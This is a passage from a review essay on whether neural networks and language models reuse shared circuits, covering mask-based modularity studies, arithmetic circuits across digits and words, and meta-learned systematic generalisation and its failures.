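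If the model used one set of slots for every task, these figures should be high throughout. Symbolic induction heads are the most similar across tasks, but even they differ sharply between synonyms and antonyms. The model seems to use the same method with partly different heads, which would make its parts general but not fully shared. Some of the computation also happens outside the heads. For letter strings, the model appears to retrieve a letter and then use later MLP blocks to find the next or previous one. This resembles the arithmetic circuit, in which heads copy any numbers and MLP blocks then apply rules about particular values.

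Other results suggest that symbolic induction heads are not specialists in pattern completion. Their scores correlated only weakly (0.11) with a standard measure of ordinary induction heads, but strongly (0.86) with a measure of heads that produce function vectors. A function vector is a state that summarises the task shown by a set of examples, and many different tasks have one. These correlations partly answer the sceptic's objection, but they also weaken the claim about variables, because a state that represents "repeat the first item" is closer to an instruction than to a slot that holds a value.

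Moving representations from one task to another would be more informative than measuring correlations. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models attach a common label to a person and that person's attribute. These labels still work when researchers move them between tasks, which is good evidence that at least the mechanism for tracking which things belong together is general.

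The experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't test whether a model can use the same name in either role, as in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Their lists draw names and foods from separate sets, so Pete can love jam but jam never loves Pete. Their transplants show that any name can fill the first slot and any food the second, but a model that represented fillers separately for each slot would also allow this. Testing transplants from one role to the other would need a single set of names for both slots.

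## Small networks trained on tasks built from known parts

Researchers have to guess which parts two tasks could share in a large language model, because nobody knows in advance how the model does either task. They can avoid this by designing the tasks themselves and training a small network from scratch. For example, if a task consists of adding two pairs of numbers, one adder would be enough for both sums, and researchers can check whether the network has one or two.

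### Masks over the weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a method that examines individual weights. They trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. Then they gave each weight a switch that could keep it or set it to zero, and trained the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The set of switches is called a mask, and the weights it keeps should be the ones needed for that part of the task.

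Networks learn by small adjustments, which don't work on a switch with only two positions. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained a score l for each weight, which set the chance of keeping it:

chance of keeping the weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

The chance began at 0.9 for every weight. Training then reduced the network's error on the chosen part of the task plus a constant times the total of all the scores. A weight's score therefore fell unless removing that weight caused errors. At the end, the mask kept every weight with a chance above 0.5. Inverting the mask removes only those weights, which shows what the network can do without them.

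Comparing neurons could be misleading here, because two functions can use different weights to compute but pass through the same neuron, which merely relays their signals. But a mask might create an ability instead of finding one, since other researchers had made untrained networks do simple tasks to some extent just by removing weights. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking about half of a network and leaving the rest intact. In almost every case accuracy fell only slightly, so the mask had probably left the original computation in place.

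### Two adders instead of one

In the simplest test of reuse, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to give the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each pair of numbers had its own input and output units. The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input over a series of steps. Random guessing would be 1% accurate.

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
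|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 2% | 100% |

The network had learned addition twice, in separate places. An ordinary feedforward network gave a similar result and was 94% accurate on c + d after the weights for a + b were removed.

To test whether their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues deliberately introduced some. They copied the weights that connect one pair to its inputs and outputs over to the other pair, which made the two pairs equivalent for the layers in between. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

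In another task, the network used the same input and output units for addition and multiplication, and an extra input specified the operation. The two operations shared more weights than the tasks in the previous experiment, mostly near the inputs and outputs. Sharing therefore depended more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation. This is another reason to be cautious about overlap counts, since two tasks may share parts only because they have the same format.

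Csordás and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is routing. To use one adder for both pairs, the network would have to bring c and d to the place where it adds a and b, in the same form. But in an ordinary network the weights that move data also change it, and training rarely finds weights that deliver both pairs in the same form. Each adder works for any two numbers but only in one position, which resembles Hinton's separate units for John in his two roles.

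They found something similar with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. A network with one part for "jump" and another for "twice" would need both for this subset, so it should still handle "jump twice" under the mask. Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations dropped sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights that produce "JUMP". This doesn't prove that each combination had its own rule, because producing a word in one fixed setting may take fewer weights than producing it in many. But the result is still hard to reconcile with a symbol for "jump" that works the same way everywhere.

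### Subnetworks for single conditions

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a similar method and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it. In the fourth, at least one of these conditions failed. The training task always combined the two conditions, so a network could have learned the combination as a single pattern.

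Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to find the weights for "inside" alone. They then compared accuracy on problems that violated only "inside" with accuracy on problems that violated only "touching". If the network handles the conditions separately, the network with only those weights should do better on the first kind of problem, and the network without them should do better on the second. They also ran this test on BERT-Small, a small language model, using sentences that combined a singular subject with a singular verb.

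The results mostly fit the expected pattern, though not always for both conditions. In image networks that had to combine "touching" with the number of shapes, "touching" had a compact subnetwork, while number seemed to be spread more widely. As a control, Lepori and colleagues trained masks on random networks. In three cases, including number, the results for trained networks did not differ significantly from those for random networks. Pretraining language models on ordinary text made the separation more consistent, but pretraining had no such benefit for image networks.

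The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lepori and colleagues point out that the earlier work on SCAN looked for the weights behind a subset of commands, not for a subnetwork that carries out "twice". The studies also tested different properties. Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network keeps different functions apart. Csordás and colleagues had also found that networks tend to do this, since addition and multiplication used largely separate weights in the middle layers. Their networks failed to reuse one function in two places, which the odd-one-out tasks did not test. In the language of 450 sentences, separation alone would not favour symbols over the middle scheme, which also keeps its pieces apart.

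### Ten ways to edit a string

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared operations that a single network had learned together. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. Six of the operations copied a string, echoed its last symbol, repeated the whole string, reversed it, swapped its first and last symbols, or shifted the first symbol to the end. The other four joined two strings or deleted one of them. Accuracy was at least 94% on the first six and 83% to almost 100% on the other four.

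They found a circuit for each operation by training a mask over the network's activity instead of its weights. The mask removed a neuron by fixing its activity at its average for that operation. To test the method, they applied it to four tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, and it recovered every neuron the programs used. Five searches for the same operation in the main network gave identical circuits, unlike the repeated searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues. But fixing removed neurons at zero instead of their average produced noticeably different circuits.

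Most pairs of circuits had an overlap index of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for copying and repeating contained roughly 13% and 20% of the neurons, and two random circuits of those sizes would have an index of about 0.09. Among the six single-string operations, the index was highest, at 0.36 to 0.42, between the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting, all of which rearrange the string.

Overlap followed similarity of function to some extent, but it poorly predicted which other tasks a circuit could do. The circuit for reversing got 1% of swaps right and no shifts. The circuit for repeating copied 90% of strings correctly, and those for echoing and swapping could also copy, which makes sense because all three operations include copying most or all of the string. The copying circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others, but it could not do their tasks.

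Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one. The table shows the accuracy of one combination on five operations.

| Operation | Swap circuit | Repeat circuit | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 94% | 21% | 84% |
| Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Shift | 7% | 1% | 31% |
| Echo | 0% | 6% | 13% |

The combined circuit was much better at reversing and shifting than either circuit alone, but it could no longer repeat. In another case, a combination of the circuits for repeating and reversing echoed the last symbol correctly 78% of the time, although neither circuit could do so alone.

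Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity. But the whole network could already do all ten operations, so adding neurons to a circuit may just have restored part of an ability that removing neurons had damaged. Adding equally many random neurons for comparison would help test this. Echoing is also not obviously a combination of repeating and reversing. The neurons outside a combined circuit stayed at their average for one of the two operations, which may still signal that operation to the rest of the network. In the table, they stayed at their average for swapping, which might explain why the combination could still swap but not repeat.

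### One adder for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) describe a much clearer case of reuse. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the answer is 17 + 19 = 36. Each number to be added could be given directly or through one of 12 variables. The sums were modulo 59, so the count returns to 0 after 58.

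The training data left out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, no problem reached 1 + 3 through a variable either. Some variables also never appeared as the first number in an addition, and others never appeared as the second. The trained network correctly answered 99.4% of problems with missing pairs and 99.6% of problems with variables in positions where they had not appeared in training.

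The network handles variables much like the one Wu and colleagues trained on chains of assignments. In the first layer, each number in an assignment is labeled with the name of the variable before it, so 17 is labeled "b", and the equals sign at the end receives the two terms of the addition, here "b" and 19. In the second layer, an attention head at the equals sign attends to the number whose label matches "b" and copies it there, along with 19. The network's only MLP block then adds the two numbers.

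Exoo and colleagues tested whether the network uses the same adder for plain numbers and variables. Just before the MLP block, the network's state was nearly the same for a problem with variables as for the same sum in plain numbers. They also ran the block on its own, giving it the two numbers in the form the attention head outputs, without any assignments. It added 99.94% of all 3,481 pairs correctly. Its neurons respond to the numbers in regular cycles, like the addition neurons in Llama.

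This network therefore avoided the duplication that Csordás and colleagues found. One likely reason is that attention can bring a number from anywhere in the text to the same position, which largely solves the routing problem. But the design also left little room for a second adder, since it had only one MLP block and each problem had only one sum. The experiment shows that a transformer can connect two sources of data to one module, but not that it would do so if it had room for separate modules.

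The missing positions look like Hadley's test of strong systematicity, but they are easier because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. A network can add 17 and 19 without representing which came first, but to understand "John loves Mary" it must represent who loves whom.

### New rules in every problem

Order does matter in the task that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, gave to a small transformer. Each problem defined its own symbols, for example

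A = red, B = blue, D = pink, B S D = pink blue pink

and then asked for the value of "A S B". Here S takes two symbols and gives the colour of the second, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The next problem might give S a different meaning. This is a form of meta-learning, the kind of training that Griffiths and colleagues recommend. After 10,000 such problems, the network solved 94% of new ones.

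Tang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads that works in three steps:

1. It works out which place each colour in the definition of S came from. Pink belongs to D, in third place, and blue to B, in first place, so S means "third, first, third". (The S itself takes up second place.)
2. It attaches the places in the question to the new colours. A is in first place and B in third, so red gets the label "first" and blue gets "third".
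3. It produces the colours with the labels "third", "first" and "third", which gives "blue red blue".

To test this, Tang and colleagues exchanged the position information for A and B at the start of the second step. As predicted, the main output head switched from red to blue and from blue to red. Shuffling the positions at random had no such systematic effect. The network's final answers changed only partly, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, because other heads that they had not edited carry out some of the same steps.

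This circuit separates what fills a place from the place itself, as Smolensky's roles and fillers were meant to. Probes also showed no sign that the network stores which function S is. It seems to keep only the pattern of places, and would handle any function of this type in the same way. With only nine symbols, nearly all of them must have appeared in both places during training, so the 94% alone is weak evidence of strong systematicity, and the exchange of positions is better evidence.

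A second network with more layers and functions of up to five symbols developed nearly the same heads. But when Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", the original network did no better than chance. It can give S almost any meaning, but apparently only when S comes second.

### Facts that work in only one step

Attention cannot solve every routing problem. Csordás and colleagues observed that a transformer could compute both products in a × b + c × d with one multiplier, applied at two positions in the same layer. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

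Questions that combine two facts raise the same difficulty. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model must find that Barack's wife is Michelle and then that Michelle was born in 1964. If it looks up facts in its early layers, it gets "Michelle" too late to look up the second fact in those layers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers whose layers all share the same weights, so a later layer can in principle look up anything an earlier one can.

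These networks were trained on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them. Five per cent of the facts appeared in training only on their own, and the test questions combined these facts. The networks showed grokking, a late and sudden improvement. They fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. About 200,000 steps later, the linking name, such as "Michelle", began to appear consistently in the middle layers on test questions. The networks learned to use it for the final answer only gradually, over roughly a million steps.

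He and colleagues shortened this considerably by adding questions that paired each withheld fact with an ordinary one, for both steps of the reasoning. The network then reached the same solution within 300,000 training steps. They conclude that the path already existed for the ordinary facts and later training connected the withheld facts to it, so grokking did not bring a new way of reasoning. When they added such questions only for the second reasoning step, accuracy still rose late, but the linking name did not appear in the middle layers. A sudden improvement alone therefore does not show that a network has the two-step circuit.

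They then taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. Networks with the two-step circuit could immediately use a new fact in the first step and combine it with an old fact in the second. When the new fact belonged in the second step, these networks often found the linking name but failed to answer. To answer, they needed either much more training or examples of the new facts in combination. Networks without the circuit failed to combine new facts with old ones at all.

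The circuit is thus only half general, because both steps use the same weights, but knowing a fact well enough to use it in the first step did not make it available in the second. In a classical system, any step could use a fact once the system had stored it. The facts here behave somewhat like the pieces of the middle scheme, which each belong to one role. However, He and colleagues tracked the linking name by reading the network's internal state without changing it, so their evidence about causes is less direct than that of Tang and colleagues.

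### Conditions that favour sharing

Limited capacity appears to encourage reuse. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then a series of versions of the same digits, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed way. After each task they froze the weights it used. The network could have handled each new version by learning only a new first layer to undo the rearrangement, but it shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier tasks while it still had free ones. It shared more only once they ran out. Freezing weights after each task is unusual, but the result fits Li and Webb's finding that a small transformer separated a rule from its tokens sooner than a larger one.

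Learning a shared part also depends on the training data. Exoo and colleagues' network needed at least a quarter of all possible pairs of numbers to learn addition in general. It also needed at least one problem with two variables for every five with none. It learned to add plain numbers in about 5,000 steps, and only then learned to fetch the values of variables. Exoo and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to show why this order favours reuse. Once the adder works, the training step that most reduces the error on problems with a variable directs attention to the number with the matching label. Connecting a new source of numbers to the existing adder is then easier than building another.

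A third condition is whether the network outputs its intermediate results. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply several functions to a string in turn, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. In one experiment, each function replaced letters according to its own random table, so no two sequences had the same overall effect. Networks that output only the final answer got 0% of the new sequences right, while those that also output the result of each function got nearly all of them right.

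With more varied functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, two sequences can have the same effect. Networks that gave only the final answer were right 70% of the time when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, but 4% when none did. They seem to have learned each sequence largely as a single function. Both types of network also did worse when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare in training. Pruthi and colleagues did not look for circuits, but the advantage of writing results down plausibly comes from putting each result back into the input, where the same layers can process it again. This avoids the problem with a × b × c.

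Architecture matters for a similar reason, since attention and layers with shared weights both make it easier for data from different sources to reach the same part. Restricting a network can also help. Christensen and colleagues' short-window network developed a reusable state, while a less restricted one apparently did not.

### From small networks to large ones

Some of these mechanisms resemble those in large models. Exoo and colleagues' network uses one adder with periodic neurons for both numbers and variables, much as Llama uses one for numbers, months and hours. The attention heads that Tang and colleagues studied keep places separate from their contents, as do those that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, but Tang and colleagues consider it an open question whether large language models use similar circuits. Researchers also tend to search large models for mechanisms they already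 know from small ones, which partly explains the resemblance.

Training may not favour sharing equally in large and small models, though. A large model has dozens of MLP blocks, so it has room for several adders, and its design doesn't require it to compute sums for months and plain additions in the same block. Llama does compute both in the same block, which is better evidence of a tendency to share than a network with only one block can provide. But superposition suggests that even large models are short of room for everything they represent, and they train on far more varied data than any of these small networks. Both the limited room and the varied data should favour sharing, if the results from small networks hold at that scale.

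Duplicates are likely to be common either way. Even in Tang and colleagues' small transformer, removing any single head did little harm, and Llama could still answer many questions without its 28 addition neurons. It may be most realistic to expect a large model to use a shared part alongside other routes to the same answer, and to rely on each to a different degree from task to task.

A clear advantage of small networks is that researchers can train them again. Exoo and colleagues' second run went through the same stages as the first, but at different times, and its late difficulty was with a different variable. This run and Tang and colleagues' second network are a start towards the training method Woydt and colleagues ask for, one that reliably produces compositional networks. But each study has only two runs, and Csordás and colleagues' networks were just as consistent in learning addition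 twice.

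## Whether shared circuits go with abilities that come together

Systematicity is the claim that some abilities come together, and shared parts are supposed to explain why. If this is true of language models, a model that uses one circuit for two related tasks should tend to succeed at both or fail at both, while a model that uses different circuits could be good at one and bad at the other. Testing this requires measuring both circuits and success rates.

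### The same sums in digits and in words

Arithmetic suits this question because anyone who can work out 2 + 5 can also work out "two plus five". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. It used 13 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and 2,000 problems that involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, after one solved example in the same format.

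They compared each problem with a copy that had the signs reversed, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, to find the neurons behind an answer. They recorded the model's own answer to each, right or wrong, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model giving the first answer rather than the second. Researchers more often look for the parts that favour the correct answer, but in Italian, where the models were nearly always wrong, that would pick out neurons that could have produced the right answer instead of the ones the model used. The circuit for each format was the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average contribution.

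| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap index of about 0.005, so all three figures are far above chance, but they are still modest. An index of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits have about a quarter of their neurons in common. For Spanish and Italian, the share is about a seventh.

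The models did better on the formats with more overlap, but three formats are too few to establish much by themselves. Spanish and Italian have almost the same overlap, even though the median accuracy in Spanish is more than twice as high. The comparison across models is more informative, but it has only 13 data points. Stronger models might also do better at everything and share more neurons, without one causing the other.

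The best evidence comes from comparing individual problems within one model. De Varda and colleagues measured how much the digit circuit's neurons contributed to each answer when problems were written in words. Answers that relied more on these neurons were more often correct. This correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and nine for Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in correctness, so whether an answer is right also depends heavily on other factors.

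When a model hardly used the digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong. When it used the circuit heavily, its answer was more likely to be right but still often wrong. Using the circuit therefore seems close to necessary for success in words, but it is not enough. De Varda and colleagues conclude that their method lets them predict failure with more confidence than success.

### Checks on the result

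The scores for individual neurons are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons. They gave the model the problem with reversed signs, set the neurons of the digit circuit to their activity on the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. The preference moved further on problems that the model solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, significant in 32, and much larger than for random neurons from the same layers.

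A second check, in Llama-3.1-8B, compared circuit use with simpler ways of predicting success. In English, circuit use accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness, close to the 11.9% for the model's uncertainty about its next token. Uncertainty was the better predictor in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). But circuit use predicted success at least as well as two probes trained on digit problems to recognise when the model would be right, and measuring it required no correct answers. It also improved the prediction when added to all the other measures. Circuit use is therefore less likely to be only a sign of an easy problem, though the problems varied a good deal in length and these controls may not remove every effect of difficulty.

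The digit circuit helped predict success on problems written in words only if it came from digit problems that the model had solved. A circuit from 1,600 problems with right answers had correlations of 0.30 to 0.38 with that success, compared with −0.05 to 0.11 for a circuit from 400 problems with wrong answers. Noise from the smaller sample could explain part of that difference.

Systematicity applies in both directions, so it matters whether the circuits for words also predict success with digits. De Varda and colleagues tested every pairing in Llama-3.1-8B, using sets of problems on which the model was 80% accurate in each format. Each format's circuit predicted success in all the others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. They take this as a sign that all four formats use a common circuit to different degrees. The highest correlations were between word formats, perhaps because those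 also share neurons that process number words.

### What the gap in accuracy means

By the standard of 1988, the accuracies themselves are poor. A typical model solved 87% of the problems when they were written in digits, but barely a third when they were written in English. People might also find it harder to add three long numbers written in words, but someone who can read English and add would be unlikely to get most of the problems wrong.

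Gaps in vocabulary, which Fodor and Pylyshyn exempted from their claim, may explain some of the errors in Italian, but the models are unlikely to lack the English word for 44.

A better explanation is that a model knows the words and can add, but often fails to convert the words into the form its adding neurons need. Similarly, a pocket calculator that can do any sum would still often fail on spoken sums if it were attached to a poor speech recogniser. This explanation fits the lopsided relationship well, because the answer will be wrong if a number never reaches the circuit in the right form, but something can still go wrong later if it does. Vegner and colleagues made a similar point about systematic representations followed by an unsystematic last step, though here the unsystematic step would come first.

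The adder could then still be symbol-like, but the model as a whole would not be. If training has to teach the conversion separately for each language, and it works only for some numbers, then the conversion is a collection of narrow rules. The correlations don't show whether the conversion or the adder is at fault, but the pattern of errors could help. A faulty conversion should cause errors with particular number words whatever the sum, while a faulty adder should cause errors with particular sums whatever the language.

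These are also fairly small models trained only to continue text, and much stronger ones may have little or no gap. The result is most useful as a comparison between answers that use the shared circuit and answers that don't.

### Whether one task keeps one circuit

The same question arises within a single format. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks and measures whether a model uses a consistent circuit for all of them. Instead of deciding whether each connection is in the circuit or not, Sun gives it a score:

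score of a connection = average error with the connection ablated − average error of the whole model

For each of two subtasks, Sun ranks all the connections by their scores, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same. Stability is the average of this correlation over pairs of subtasks, with more weight on common subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, stability is the lowest of the averages. Because every connection has a score, this measure avoids the overlap index's problem of depending on a cutoff.

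In the first of three case studies, Gemma 2 2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each combination of lengths. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for "the same circuit", the subtasks fell into roughly five families, including sums with a longer first number, sums with a longer second number, and sums of equally long numbers. With a threshold of 0.4, they all fell into one family, so all the sums share some circuitry.

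Swapping the two numbers in a sum is the nearest thing in arithmetic to swapping John and Mary, and it ought to be easier, because the answer stays the same. But Gemma was generally more accurate when the first number was longer, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Here, subtasks that used different circuits did also differ in accuracy. Accuracy also fell steeply between neighbouring subtasks from different families, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number. Within two of the families it declined smoothly, and Sun fitted the decline almost perfectly with an exponential curve, though the fit is less impressive because the curve had three adjustable numbers and each family had only about eight points.

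The second case study tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. Brackets make no difference in expressions like "not (not (True))", so a model that has learned what "not" means should treat it like "not not True". Phi-1.5 used detectably different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and adding brackets reduced its accuracy by 40%. Brackets do matter in expressions with "and". For example, "not (False and False)" is true, while "not False and False" is false. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but this time its accuracy held up.

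A difference between circuits was therefore a bad sign in one task and harmless in the other. Sun explains that stability is desirable only where the subtasks call for the same procedure. This is sensible, but it means the measure can predict failure only if someone already knows which problems should be treated alike.

In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B judged sports statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because Cazorla is a soccer player. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more accurate and their circuits more stable. But the five "subtasks" were random groups of similar questions, so stability here only measures how much the circuit varies from one sample to the next, as Sun acknowledges.

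Sun also accepts that two different circuits can run the same algorithm, but argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalise better. In copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the edges that seemed specific to either rare or common words worked for both, which is a reason for caution about this argument.

### A training method that was meant to settle the matter

A separate dispute, about behaviour alone, is whether a training method already exists that reliably produces systematic networks. Lake and Baroni (2023) say they have one in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, and present it as an answer to the 1988 challenge. *Explainability Through Systematicity* quotes Smolensky as calling it a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic".

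Their test used an invented language whose phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. If "dax", "wif" and "lug" mean red, green and blue, then "dax fep" means red red red, "wif blicket dax" means green red green, and "dax kiki lug" means blue red. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green, because "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new phrases. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, so people had to combine it with other words for the first time when they interpreted new phrases containing it.

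Lake and Baroni used a form of meta-learning. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 problems of this kind, each with its own invented language, and kept its weights fixed during the test.

| Measure | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The transformer's figures come from answers sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always gave its most probable answer, the most systematic of ten training runs was right every time. The close match to people is partly by design, because the training data included human-like mistakes at about the rate people make them. But practice cut the error rate on new uses of "jump" in the SCAN commands to 0.22%, from 99.27% with ordinary training.

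The method failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer outputs and on three kinds of new sentence structure in a similar test. Lake and Baroni wrote that it works only on problems that resemble those in training, though the phrases in them can be new.

### Failures inside and outside the practised range

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the model that Lake and Baroni had trained to give only correct answers. They kept the examples from the human experiment, generated 100 other phrases in the same language, and tried every assignment of words to colours. The model got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

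One difficult phrase, with the invented words put into English, was "red surround blue after blue thrice". The examples showed blue only by itself, and the right answer is blue blue blue red blue red. The model could interpret the same phrase with blue in all three places, but with red in the first place it was right for only 46% of the assignments, or 70% if a second way of grouping the words also counts as correct. Accuracy also depended on which colour was new. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, although the colours are interchangeable in the language.

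Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times the word for "thrice" repeats a colour. In training, the rules had always produced between two and eight circles. The model could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to give it only once. It failed even when the question was one of the examples and it only had to copy the answer. When they trained a new model without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although it had practised three and five.

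Lake suggested to them by email that the fixed order of the examples might be causing the trouble with the phrase about red and blue. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy on it from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% with the more generous scoring. But the order should not matter to a system that has learned the rules. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, had already defended the approach more generally, arguing that networks traditionally failed at systematic generalisation because their training neither rewarded it nor let them practise it. On this view, when a network fails on rules it has not practised, that is a reason to train it on more kinds of rule.

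Lake and Baroni had predicted the failures outside the range of two to eight, so those failures are weak evidence against them. The failures inside the range are harder to explain away. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 problems Lake and Baroni used for validation combined the same types of rule as some training problem, when they ignored the particular words and colours. Even so, the model was right only 41% of the time on the worst of these problems.

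A newer study separates the two kinds of failure. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the transformer, which was 95.2% accurate on the validation problems. But its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases, a length it had been trained on.

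Their most informative test used two rules, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that preserves it. The examples demonstrated each rule and both ways of combining the two. The model then had to interpret phrases that applied three rules. It got none right when the order was reversing, preserving, reversing, and 2.6% right when the order was preserving, reversing, preserving. Yet when the researchers asked separately for the inner part, and for the outer part with the inner one already worked out, it answered both correctly in at least 98.8% of cases. It could also apply the reversing rule three times in a row without error. One of Lake and Baroni's original models failed in the same way.

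The model has each ability the phrase requires but cannot combine them, which is very close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said could not happen in a mind. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it puts new words into patterns it has practised and does not work out the rules. They doubt that more practice would help, since practising this combination would only add one more pattern, but they say that training on a wider range of rules would test this directly. Nobody has tested people on these phrases, so the comparison with humans is incomplete.

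Evidence from inside a small transformer suggests how such a gap could arise. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) describe much the same place-tracking circuit as in their later study. Each problem in their task applied just one function, and nothing in the circuit passes the result of one function to another. Lake and Baroni's network is larger and was trained on chains of functions, so it may work differently. If it relies on a similar method, it would probably handle new words easily but new arrangements badly.

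### Whether the correlation favours an account

De Varda and colleagues say that they can't tell which algorithm the shared neurons run, and that they have no theory of why circuit use correlates with success. A general adder would explain the correlation, because the model should correctly solve any problem in words that reaches it. A bag of heuristics would also explain it. Naganna and colleagues found that neurons with narrow rules respond to the same calculation in several forms. If "ninety plus seventy" activates the neurons for results between 150 and 180, the model will probably answer correctly and will also count as using the digit circuit. If it doesn't, the model will probably fail.

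The correlation is therefore evidence against a separate mechanism for each format, but it gives little reason to prefer any one of the remaining accounts. It also doesn't show that one ability depends on the other. Ablation, as with Llama's 28 addition neurons, is better evidence of that.

The experiment could be more decisive if researchers found the digit circuit using only sums below 100, then checked whether its use predicts success on sums between 150 and 180 written in words. If the circuit is a general adder, its use should predict success about equally well in both ranges. If it is made of rules for particular ranges, its use should predict success much less well in the higher range, though probably still to some extent, because a neuron for results ending in 8 would be useful in both.

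Failures like those in Willkomm and colleagues' experiment are more informative than the correlation, because the accounts differ on them. A list of memorised phrases could not handle new words, and a symbol system with an unrestricted combining rule would not fail on the whole after getting both parts right. This network seems to treat words as variables but to have only narrow rules for arranging them. A defender of the implementational account could call it a symbol system with gaps, like Aizawa's machine that writes "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", but would have to explain where the gaps come from.
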